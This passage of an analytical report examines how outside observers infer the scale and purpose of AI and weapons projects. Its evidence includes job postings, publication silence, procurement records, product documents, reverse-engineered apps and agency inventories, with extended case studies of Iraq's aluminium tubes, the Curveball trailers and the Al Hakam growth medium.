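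DeepSeek's job advertisements didn't show how large the site would be. In July, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the project, of a one-gigawatt site that would partly open by the end of 2027 or early 2028. The advertisements had therefore revealed the location more than a year and a half before the planned opening. In August, Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* reported that the company was also seeking electrical, cooling and civil engineers. That fits a construction project, but a training site and a serving site would require the same skills.

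Job advertisements can also describe a product. Epoch AI found 15 open jobs at OpenAI for a consumer device, including one for a software engineer to build its camera system. Epoch AI thinks advertisements are most informative about new projects, such as this device. For an existing product, it is hard to tell whether a new employee would add something or maintain what is there.

Tremendous' blog post *I dug into 1000 OpenAI Anthropic jobs* (2026) noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were both advertising jobs that required Top Secret clearance. The jobs were in sales, so the advertisements were good evidence that both companies wanted national security customers, but weak evidence that either was building a military system. A salesperson may need a clearance just to discuss an intelligence agency's requirements, even if the product is the same model that everyone else uses. The post therefore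 went too far in concluding that both companies were "building" in defence.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) is a less clear case. It reported 17 openings in March, several of them for work on AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant human direction. DeepSeek clearly wanted to do more of this work. But "pivot" implies that it was also turning away from something else, and to establish that, an observer would need to know how many people already worked on agents and whether hiring for other projects had slowed.

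Employers also advertise jobs they never fill. A company may lose its funding, hire someone internally, or keep an advertisement online to collect applications for a project it hasn't approved. Because a company can advertise without committing to a project, a single vacancy is weak evidence. A cluster of specialised jobs in an unlikely city is much stronger, especially if they stay open for months and the company then starts advertising for the people who would run the finished site.

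Generic wording also causes false alarms. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, examined US advertisements that mentioned AI between July 2024 and June 2025. About a quarter gave little indication of how the employee would use it, so counting those advertisements as AI projects would mostly measure the term's popularity.

An employer that wants secrecy can hire through personal contacts or reassign its own staff instead of advertising. A lack of job advertisements is therefore weak evidence that there is no project.

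### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

One famous inference came from an absence of publications. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Flyorov was surprised that Western physicists didn't respond. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he looked through the foreign physics journals at a university library in Voronezh. He found no new work on nuclear fission, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing.

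Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Soviet officials and, in April 1942, to Stalin, urging the government to start its own programme. American physicists had indeed been withholding papers on fission since 1940, under a voluntary system they had organised themselves.

The silence was strong evidence because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and a subject that active doesn't normally go quiet by itself. The war was another possible explanation, since many physicists had moved to work on radar. That would have reduced publication on many subjects, but it was less likely to have ended it on the most exciting one.

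Flyorov couldn't tell from the journals how far the Americans had got or whether a bomb would work. Stalin's government had better evidence, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. Flyorov's letter was probably not the main reason the government restarted work on uranium in September 1942.

The same inference would be much weaker for AI today, because leading companies routinely keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method. A company that publishes little could have a secret military project or could just be protecting its products. A researcher who disappears from the author lists may have moved from a university to a company that doesn't let its staff publish. Silence would be stronger evidence if several groups that normally publish stopped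 writing about one narrow subject at the same time but kept publishing on others.

### How many people does a project need?

Staff are a source of evidence even when a company publishes nothing, because they talk to friends, change jobs and sometimes report wrongdoing. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

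Published credits give a rough idea of how many people work on a large AI model. GPT-4 had 85 core contributors, while Google's Gemini had 712. Companies decide whom to credit, so the difference doesn't mean that Gemini needed eight times as many people. Both numbers also leave out many people who would notice a large project, such as electricians at the data centre and staff at the chip supplier. A group that copied known methods might need far fewer than 85 researchers.

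Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that someone exposes it that year is about 10% with 10 people, 57% with 85, and over 99.9% with 712. The 1% is invented, and real people don't decide independently. A government that chooses loyal staff, watches them and threatens their families might keep a project of several hundred people secret for years, while an angry workforce could expose one much sooner.

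Automated research weakens this evidence. As AI systems take over more of the coding and experiments, a project needs fewer researchers, so there are fewer job advertisements, fewer people changing jobs and fewer potential whistleblowers. If a company stops hiring researchers, it may have slowed down or it may have automated the work, so an observer could be badly wrong to treat a drop in vacancies as a pause.

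A company that replaces researchers with AI systems needs more compute to run them, and it still needs people to install the cooling equipment and maintain the chips. Advertisements for electricians may therefore remain useful after advertisements for researchers have disappeared. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. If research needs fewer people, those two will lose much of the benefit of that monitoring, because a government will be able to select and watch the few who remain more easily.

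## Can outsiders tell what a deployed AI system is used for?

Most purchases and job advertisements are made before a system starts running. Once it is running, the operator can change what it does without buying anything or hiring anyone. A bank could turn its customer-service chatbot into a tool for screening loan applicants by rewriting its instructions and connecting it to different records, and nobody outside would see a difference.

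General-purpose models make this even harder, because thousands of organisations with different aims may use the same one. According to Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the chairman of the US House committee on China said in January that the Chinese military had used DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so a military unit could start using one without a contract or the company's knowledge. Even complete knowledge of DeepSeek's buildings and staff might not reveal that use.

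Observers therefore look for evidence about a particular deployment, such as what the buyer ordered, what the maker wrote about the product, or the software itself.

### ICE's order from Palantir

In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, ordered a system called ImmigrationOS from Palantir, an American company whose software combines and searches large collections of data. ICE's notice justifying the purchase, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), lists three functions: helping to select people for arrest, tracking in near real time who was leaving the country voluntarily, and managing each case from identification to removal. ICE wanted a prototype before 25 September. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reported that ICE called Palantir the "only source" able to deliver in time, and that Palantir's spokesperson did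 not answer questions about the company's role.

Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of who will use a system and what it is meant to do. But the notice's description doesn't mention AI. Software can select people for arrest with machine learning or with a simple filter on visa dates, so an observer who listed ImmigrationOS as an AI deployment on this evidence would be relying on Palantir's reputation.

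Observers can learn little about the system's size from the award amounts, which don't show how many people it tracks. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Wired put the April award at $30 million. In September, ICE gave Palantir a separate support award worth $29,898,236, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. An observer could easily mistake the two awards for one contract.

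The September award is better evidence that the system is in use. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* reported that, according to the award notice, ICE's removal branch was already using it. The award also covers maintenance, and agencies seldom pay to maintain software they never received.

ICE wrote in April that it would use the system to select people "based on ICE enforcement priorities", especially members of criminal organisations, violent criminals and people who had overstayed their visas. Officials can change those priorities with a memo, and the same software would then select different people under the same contract.

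ICE also bought the prototype by modifying an existing order for its case-management system, and published the notice six days after the award. Someone who searched only for new contracts could have missed the purchase.

### Seventy-six thousand surveillance notices

A single contract may be unusual, so some researchers collect thousands. ChinaFile, an online magazine from the Asia Society, studied how Chinese officials bought surveillance technology between 2004 and May 2020. Its researchers searched the government's procurement website for notices that contained both a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and the name of an office responsible for monitoring the public. They found 76,375 notices. One purchase can produce several notices, so they also made a smaller set of the 22,061 that announced a winning bidder.

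At least 998 Chinese counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The phrase "human face" appeared in one award notice in 2009 and in about 470 in 2019. This is strong evidence about the country as a whole, because no single misleading notice could produce the trend.

Some notices also explained why officials wanted the equipment. Xiqiao, a town of roughly 300,000 people in southern China, planned to put 300 face-recognition cameras at the entrances of places such as restaurants, kindergartens and a martial arts gym. Its officials wrote that their purchases would help with "the difficult problem of how to control people". The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) also found that some of the bidding documents ChinaFile had collected described the buyers' strategic thinking at length.

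These explanations are the best evidence of intent in any of the procurement records, but they are rare. About 7,000 notices had supplementary documents, and only several hundred explained the purchase in detail. According to ChinaFile, private intermediaries post the notices and create the supplements, so some of the reasoning may be theirs rather than the police's. Different governments also used identical wording. Two counties in Gansu, for example, described the same system for giving everyone on camera a daily risk score. The second county's document shows that the idea had spread, but it's weak evidence that officials there had thought about it.

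The most striking gap is in Xinjiang, where the government was building its most intrusive surveillance. Only 176 of the notices came from there, though a share proportional to its population, nearly 2% of China's, would have been about 1,400. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted notices after news reports about them. An observer who trusted the count would have concluded that Xinjiang was one of the least heavily watched regions in China.

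ChinaFile also cautions that purchases don't reliably predict what officials install or how well they use it. A count of face-recognition cameras may be too low, because face-recognition software can work with any camera whose picture is sharp enough. A town that only records its streets could start identifying the people in them by adding software to cameras it bought years earlier.

### The "Uyghur alert"

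Product documents can show what a system does even when they don't name a buyer. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) described a test report that Huawei had marked confidential. IPVM, a trade publication on security cameras, had found it on Huawei's European website. The January 2018 report covers a test of face-recognition software from Megvii, a Chinese AI company, on Huawei's servers and cameras. One of the "basic functions" that passed was a "Uyghur alert". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, where by credible estimates the government was holding up to a million people in camps.

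Huawei replied that the report was "simply a test" and that the system had not been applied in the real world. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, but published no direct answer from the company. Megvii said that its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but wouldn't discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander".

Huawei's reply strengthens the evidence, because by calling the document a test, Huawei accepted that it was genuine. Huawei also deleted the report after IPVM asked about it, but it would probably have done that whether or not any police force was using the software, so the deletion is very weak evidence of police use.

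The report therefore shows that the system was AI, who made it and one thing it could do. Unlike a data centre's capabilities, this one is also good evidence of purpose, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a police camera system to raise an alarm when it detects a member of one ethnic group.

The report doesn't say where anyone deployed the software or on how many cameras. Other evidence makes some use more likely. Healy (2021), testifying for IPVM to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, said that government tenders specifically requiring Uyghur face detection were commonplace. IPVM had also identified a dozen police departments that used such technology. But police who wanted it didn't need Huawei and Megvii, because China's three largest makers of security cameras also sold it.

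### A police app taken apart

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, examined the software itself. In early 2018, the organisation obtained a copy of a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central surveillance system. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to see how it works. They used the code to recreate many of the screens that officers would see.

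The app prompted officers to collect personal details, report suspicious people and investigate anyone the central system had flagged. The system flagged people for using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad too long or driving a car registered to someone else. Officers had to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. When the system flagged someone at a checkpoint, the code offered three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

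The authorities presented the system as a defence against terrorism. Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the system looked for had no clear connection to terrorism, and concluded that fighting terrorism was not a central goal. The app's menus are much stronger evidence of purpose than an official statement, because the developers wrote them for police officers and had no reason to fake them for foreigners. Human Rights Watch's reading also had some outside support, since a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots and former residents described police asking for the kinds of details that the forms required.

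Even so, the organisation had no username for the app and didn't connect to its servers, and it described the central system as "largely a black box". The code didn't reveal how many people the system had flagged, how often officers followed its prompts, or how much AI was involved. Much of the system seemed to apply simple rules, such as sending an officer to investigate whenever a car's driver was not its registered owner.

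Human Rights Watch also made a mistake about a supplier. The app contained code from Face++, Megvii's face-recognition product, and the first version of the study said the app used it. The claim was easy to believe because, according to IPVM, the New York Times had named Megvii only weeks earlier as a seller of technology for recognising Uyghurs. The South China Morning Post reported that the organisation issued a correction the next month. The Face++ code didn't work, nobody had ever used it, and Megvii seemed not to have helped develop the app. Programmers often leave unused code in a product, so a company's code inside an app is weak evidence that the company worked on it.

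### Sixteen chips and a satellite

In December 2026, CNBC linked an AI model to a satellite that Iran had reportedly used to watch American bases. Researchers at Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites, built the model. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it on 15 million satellite images, using 16 Nvidia A800 chips for 150 days. Even at full speed, those chips would have reached only around a hundredth of the AI Act's training-compute threshold, so a regulator looking for large training runs would have ignored them.

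The paper also shows how easily such a model can be put to a new use. The researchers trained a general model to recognise features in satellite images, then added a small component for each task. To find construction cranes in part of Shenzhen, they trained a detector on about 25,000 labelled images. Someone with labelled images of military aircraft could presumably train one to find them without buying more chips. Yi and colleagues list "national security surveillance", farming and city planning among the established uses of the Jilin-1 satellites.

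According to InternetUA's *Китайський супутниковий ШІ навчали на чипах Nvidia* (2026), a Ukrainian account of CNBC's report, the evidence about the satellite comes from leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times analysed in April. The documents indicated that Iran's Revolutionary Guard agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Jilin-1 satellite called TEE-01B. The satellite photographed bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan before and after Iranian strikes around March 2026. China's Foreign Ministry denies that the satellite network was connected to Iran's operations.

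The available records do not establish whether the model ever processed those photographs, according to The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026). InternetUA reports the same of the documents CNBC examined. A headline can hide this gap. The one on Shilov (2026), *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, adds that the firm then sold a satellite to Iran and that "Tehran used it" to target American bases. A hurried reader could take "it" to mean the AI rather than the satellite. The headline also puts the training before the sale. Iran agreed to the deal in September 2024 and the paper appeared in July 2025, but those dates don't show which came first.

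The shared company makes a connection more likely than it would be for a random model, but Iran didn't need a model. It already knew where the bases were, and a person can count tanker aircraft in a photograph. Another company's AI might also have helped. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms in May, including MizarVision, that had used AI to pinpoint American jets and fuel depots and published the results.

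The evidence shows what the model is, how much compute its training took and who owns it. The leaked documents are good evidence of who controlled the satellite. But an observer still doesn't know whether the model did any work for Iran, which is the claim that made the story news.

### What agencies declare

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI, which gives outsiders something to check their guesses against. A memo from the White House budget office set 28 January 2026 as the date for agencies to start publishing their 2025 inventories. Law enforcement was the most common use in the inventory from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Most outsiders would have guessed that from what the department does.

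Outsiders would have found Palantir's part harder to guess. FedScoop reported that the company appeared in the department's inventory for the first time, although people had long considered it a familiar supplier. Either its older software contained nothing that the department counted as AI, or the department had left it out of earlier inventories.

The new entry is for a tool called ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes generative AI that extracts addresses from messy records, such as rap sheets and warrants, so that officers can use them to build leads. An outsider might have expected a broader tool that chooses whom to arrest, because the name resembles the first function in the ImmigrationOS notice, "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization". The entry lists the tool as "deployed", a status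 that contracts often leave unclear. The department had presumed the tool was "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards, but then decided it was not.

Press reports gave a different impression. In April, the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) published a letter to the department citing a 404 Media article, whose title called ELITE the app that ICE uses to find neighbourhoods to raid. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the inventory covers what the AI does and the article covers what officers do with the result. Read alone, the inventory could make ELITE seem like a clerical aid, and the article could suggest that the AI chooses the neighbourhoods.

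The department also has an interest in describing its tools modestly, so its entry is more reliable for correcting guesses about the technology than about the consequences. Another source on how officers use ELITE is an ICE officer's December 2025 testimony in a federal court in Oregon, which Goldman's letter cites. Unlike an inventory, a witness under oath can be asked follow-up questions by lawyers.

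## Why were Iraq's aluminium tubes misread?

In 2001, American intelligence analysts had samples of Iraq's aluminium tubes. They could measure them, test the metal and spin them in a laboratory, and most of their agencies still misjudged what the tubes were for. Outside observers seldom get to examine a deployed AI system, but this case suggests that lack of access may not be the only reason they misjudge its purpose.

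That spring, intelligence reports showed that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, whose thin-walled tubes, called rotors, spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs. The rival explanation was that they were casings for small artillery rockets. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), President Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge parts before the 2003 invasion. Investigators who searched Iraq afterwards found that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

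Two official inquiries examined the mistake in detail. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* in 2005.

### What Iraq ordered

The CIA compared the tubes with known centrifuges in a chart that American agencies published in their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The chart left out the most useful comparison, the tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 as parts of its own 81 mm rocket. The table below adds the rocket tubes and uses the Senate committee's corrected figures.

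| | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Tubes Iraq declared for its rocket in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Iraq's early oil-bearing centrifuge | 651 mm | 84 mm | 96 mm | 6 mm | Duralumin |
| Beams centrifuge (American, 1940s) | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.175 mm | Duralumin |
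| Closest Zippe centrifuge (1950s design) | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm | 2000-series aluminium |

The tubes matched the rocket in every respect. They matched the Zippe centrifuge only in inner diameter, and were close to the Beams centrifuge only in length and wall thickness. The CIA cited both resemblances, but a rotor has to follow one design. When Senate staff asked which design Iraq would have built, neither the CIA's analysts nor its contractors could tell them. An analyst with several centrifuges to choose from can find one that resembles almost any tube in some measurement.

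The CIA's chart also gave the Zippe rotor a wall 2.8 mm thick, close to that of the Iraqi tubes. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, asked the designer, Gernot Zippe, who confirmed that his rotor walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

The other key measurement was the tolerance, meaning how far a finished part may differ from its specified size. Army analysts thought Iraq's wall tolerance of 0.1 mm was tighter than a rocket needed. But the American Mark 66 rocket has nearly the same limit, 0.1 mm above the specified thickness and 0.05 mm below. The Energy Department would have expected about 0.01 mm for tubes meant for use as rotors without further work. If Iraq had planned to shave the walls down, it would have had no reason to pay for precise ones.

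### Who believed what

The CIA quickly concluded that the tubes had little use except for enriching uranium, and told senior officials so on 10 April 2001. The Energy Department replied the next day that they were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and the buyers were haggling over prices with several suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. The department couldn't yet name a weapon that fitted, but within a month it had identified the 81 mm rocket and learned that Iraq had held 160,000 similar tubes in 1989.

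The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, disagreed, judging the tubes poorly suited to rocket casings because the walls were too thick and the tolerances too tight. The Defense Intelligence Agency sided with the CIA, and the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department.

In October 2002, the agencies published the joint assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of them considered Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. Those reports later proved to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding the programme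 inadequate.

That made the Energy Department's dissent much easier to ignore. One of its analysts later admitted to the WMD Commission that the department hadn't wanted to say just before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

### Evidence that fitted both explanations

Every agency agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into centrifuge rotors. This did little to show whether Iraq wanted them for centrifuges or rockets, because they could be used for either. The CIA still put a lot of effort into proving that the tubes could work as rotors. The 2002 estimate cited a test in which a tube spun at 60,000 revolutions a minute.

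In January 2003, the CIA reported that one of the tubes had spun for two hours at 90,000 revolutions per minute, a speed that a working centrifuge rotor would have to hold for years. It corrected the report in May, after questions from the Energy Department. Only one of 31 tests had reached that speed without visible damage, and it had lasted 65 minutes. Tubes that spun slightly faster lost their shape.

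The CIA hadn't invited the Energy Department to take part in the spin tests. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," the CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff. Even a perfect result would have added little, since nobody disputed that the tubes could be made to spin.

The alloy was no better evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate described 7075-T6 as more expensive than other readily available materials that would work for a rocket. But engineers who design American rockets told the Senate committee that it is the usual choice around the world for cheap rockets, because it is light, strong and easy to work. Iraq also wanted the surface anodised, or given a protective coating. The CIA connected this with centrifuges, but bare aluminium already resists uranium gas, and anodising is standard in making missiles. Iraq had lost thousands of earlier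 rocket tubes to corrosion because it stored them outdoors.

Some of the evidence pointed towards rockets, but the agencies counted it as evidence for centrifuges. Iraq tested the tubes by filling them to high pressure. This is a normal test for a rocket motor, which has to contain burning fuel, but not a known test for a centrifuge rotor. The CIA's contractors treated it as a substitute for a spin test.

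Iraq's order for 60,000 tubes was also oddly large for centrifuges. The Energy Department estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 would be enough for a plant that made material for two bombs a year. The CIA answered that Iraq always ordered too much. The Army's analysts argued that 60,000 was too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in under a week of war. They hadn't compared the order with Iraq's rocket production. At about 10,000 rockets a year, the tubes would have lasted about six years.

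A centrifuge also needs bearings, end caps and many other parts. The tubes would have made at least 32,000 centrifuges, but the committee received no reports that Iraq was trying to buy the thousands of other components.

### Secrecy, price and Saddam Hussein's interest

Iraq bought the tubes through middlemen and hid its name. According to a book passage quoted in National Review, an Iraqi agent who tried to recover a seized shipment claimed the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon. Analysts thought so much concealment pointed to a nuclear project.

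Iraq's secrecy about the tubes would have been evidence that they were for centrifuges if Iraq had bought its rocket parts openly. But UN sanctions banned Iraq from importing these tubes for any purpose, so a rocket engineer had as much reason to lie as a nuclear one. Iraq even used front companies to buy everyday goods that it could have bought legally, partly because UN approval was slow and partly because hidden deals made it easier for officials to take a cut. The secrecy therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the CIA staff who monitored Iraq's trade under the sanctions could have pointed this out.

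The price was also a poor clue. The 2002 estimate said Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube suggested "a special project of national interest". Most reports gave a price of $15 or $16, and one gave $10. An American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances. At $17.50 each, the whole order of 60,000 would have cost about a million dollars, which is not much for a country trying to build a bomb.

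The estimate also listed Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the purchase. That claim came from a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had met with the service's officer disagreed about what the officer had said. Even if the report was right, Saddam might have been following the order because foreign authorities had already seized an earlier shipment.

All three clues showed, at most, that Iraq wanted the tubes badly. The analysts concluded that the tubes were for a nuclear project because they already thought that only such a project could matter so much to Iraq.

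### How the doubts disappeared

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than American agencies had believed, and Iraq kept hiding parts of that programme until 1995. Given this history, it was reasonable to start with fairly high odds that Iraq was trying again. The mistake was to interpret each new piece of evidence to fit that suspicion. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the Army's analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story", so they treated a denial as a sign of guilt, just as they would have treated a confession.

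The rocket could have been a cover story, but that was a poor explanation for why the tubes matched it exactly. Tubes for rockets were banned too. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme, pointed out after the war that pretending to make rockets would hardly have helped, because Iraq had difficulty importing anything.

Analysts could easily have checked whether the tubes matched a rocket. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, whose tubes have the same dimensions and alloy. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges, according to the WMD Commission. The Army's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket when they declared the tubes unsuitable for it. The Energy Department had published those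 dimensions in a paper a year earlier, but the analysts said they had never received it.

The Army analysts' error then spread to other assessments. The CIA became more confident because the Army's experts agreed with it. In September 2002, the CIA gave the Army's analysis to a team of contractors, who spoke to nobody at the Energy Department and concluded within a day that the tubes suited centrifuges better than rockets. The 2002 estimate then cited the Army again. A policymaker would have seen several expert opinions against rockets, but all of them relied partly on two Army analysts who hadn't looked up the rocket.

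The CIA didn't treat specialists consistently. It deferred to the Army's analysts on rockets, calling them the national experts, but overruled the Energy Department on centrifuges, where the department had the same standing. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine more assessments of the tubes without adding any new support for its view, and most went only to senior officials. George Tenet, who led the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told senators that he hadn't known of the disagreement until September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

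The Senate committee called another fault "layering", which means building a judgement on earlier judgements and leaving out their uncertainty. The committee's clearest example concerned chemical weapons. Analysts thought a certain type of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological activity. They took sightings of the truck as a sign that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons. They then relied largely on that judgement to conclude that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and might have 500 tonnes, a figure the final estimate gave without mentioning the truck.

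If three such steps each had an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three were right, and so the conclusion too, would be about 51%. These numbers are invented. The committee found that the estimate presented many of the analysts' judgments as known facts.

### What inspectors found

International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made the tubes one of its main subjects of investigation. It found a working rocket factory, 13,000 finished rockets and a stock of old tubes, many of them corroded. Iraqi officials said the country would run out of usable tubes within 12 to 18 months.

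The agency also explained the tight tolerances. An Iraqi engineer said that his ministry had ordered him to improve the rocket without changing its design much, so he could only change the tolerances. Inspectors found from the paperwork that each time he asked the ministry for a tighter tolerance, a matching request went to suppliers. This was much stronger evidence than the engineer's word, because to fake it Iraq would have had to invent years of office records that agreed with purchase requests already in foreign hands.

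On 7 March 2003, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The CIA rejected this and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the war, agreed with the IAEA that the tubes were for rockets. Iraq already owned 500 tonnes of aluminium shafts 120 mm across, a better size for a centrifuge, and was using them to make rockets. But the WMD Commission relates that the group also found that Iraq, just before the war, was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, so it's not obvious why it still wanted such precise ones from abroad. The group attributed this mostly to frightened engineers and a domineering boss who demanded quick results. Correct explanations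 often leave some facts unexplained, and an analyst who demanded a perfect fit would have rejected the rocket explanation too.

### Trailers for making hydrogen

In May 2003, the CIA announced that American-led forces had found two trailers that were probably mobile factories for biological weapons. The idea that Iraq had such factories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had supplied almost 100 reports about them through a foreign intelligence service. Those reports were the main basis for the claim in the 2002 estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. American analysts had no direct access to Curveball, and the military service that circulated his reports never vetted him.

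Curveball had described trailers driving through one site, but satellite pictures showed a wall across their route. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. Three other informants seemed to support him, but one later withdrew his story, and American officials had already been warned that another was a fabricator.

When officials showed Curveball photographs of the captured trailers, he picked out parts he said were like those he had described. This couldn't confirm his story, because he was its source. The CIA withdrew his reports as fabrications in May 2004. The Iraq Survey Group examined the trailers thoroughly and concluded they were almost certainly built only to make hydrogen, which armies use to fill weather balloons.

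Tanks, pipes and pumps on a trailer could have many uses. Analysts took them for a weapons factory because Curveball had led them to expect one. If they had discounted his reports, they would have had little reason to think of biological weapons.

### Growth medium at Al Hakam

Some years earlier, UN inspectors had correctly identified a biological weapons plant in Iraq from a purchase that looked just as ambiguous at first. Iraq said the plant, Al Hakam, made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide, according to the Middle East Policy Council, but its large fermentation tanks can also grow anthrax. Iraq had kept the plant so secret that the American-led coalition didn't bomb it in 1991 (UN, 2005).

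Visiting Al Hakam didn't settle what it was for. One inspection team concluded in 1994 that it could not be used to make weapons, which infuriated some of the team's members, according to CBW Events. That autumn, inspectors tried to account for all the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired, and this strengthened their suspicions, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

Growth medium is the food laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, and Iraq claimed it had bought the medium for them. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total, and it had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

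Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq said hospitals had used the missing 20 tonnes, but at the declared rate hospitals could have used only about 1.4 tonnes between 1988 and 1994.

Iraq also called the order a one-off mistake. But a clerk who added a couple of zeros would probably have ordered too much of what hospitals normally use, in the usual packages. Iraq had bought only a few types, not including the ones hospitals used most, in packages too large for diagnostic work.

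Iraq began to admit the truth in July 1995. Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected that August, and Iraq then admitted making large quantities of biological agents. The UN supervised the destruction of Al Hakam's weapons facilities in 1996. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group that the insecticide work had been a cover for the plant's equipment.

The amount of growth medium was revealing because inspectors could calculate the most that the innocent explanation would account for, and Iraq had bought almost 200 times that. The same test would have cleared the tubes, since 60,000 was a plausible number for a country that had once held 160,000 for the same rocket. Unlike most outside observers, the inspectors could also demand records, count what was left and make Iraq explain the difference. Even so, the medium proved only that somebody in Iraq had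 been growing bacteria on an industrial scale. Inspectors needed other evidence to connect this with the Al Hakam plant, including equipment there that didn't suit making animal feed.

The test would be harder to apply to AI chips, because a large cloud company can find customers for almost as many as it can buy, so even a very large order can look plausible. It could work for a buyer with a narrow stated purpose. If the air force medical university that sought eight Nvidia chips had asked for 80,000, medical research would have been about as implausible an explanation as hospital use was for Iraq's order.

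## How have judgements about other suspect sites turned out?

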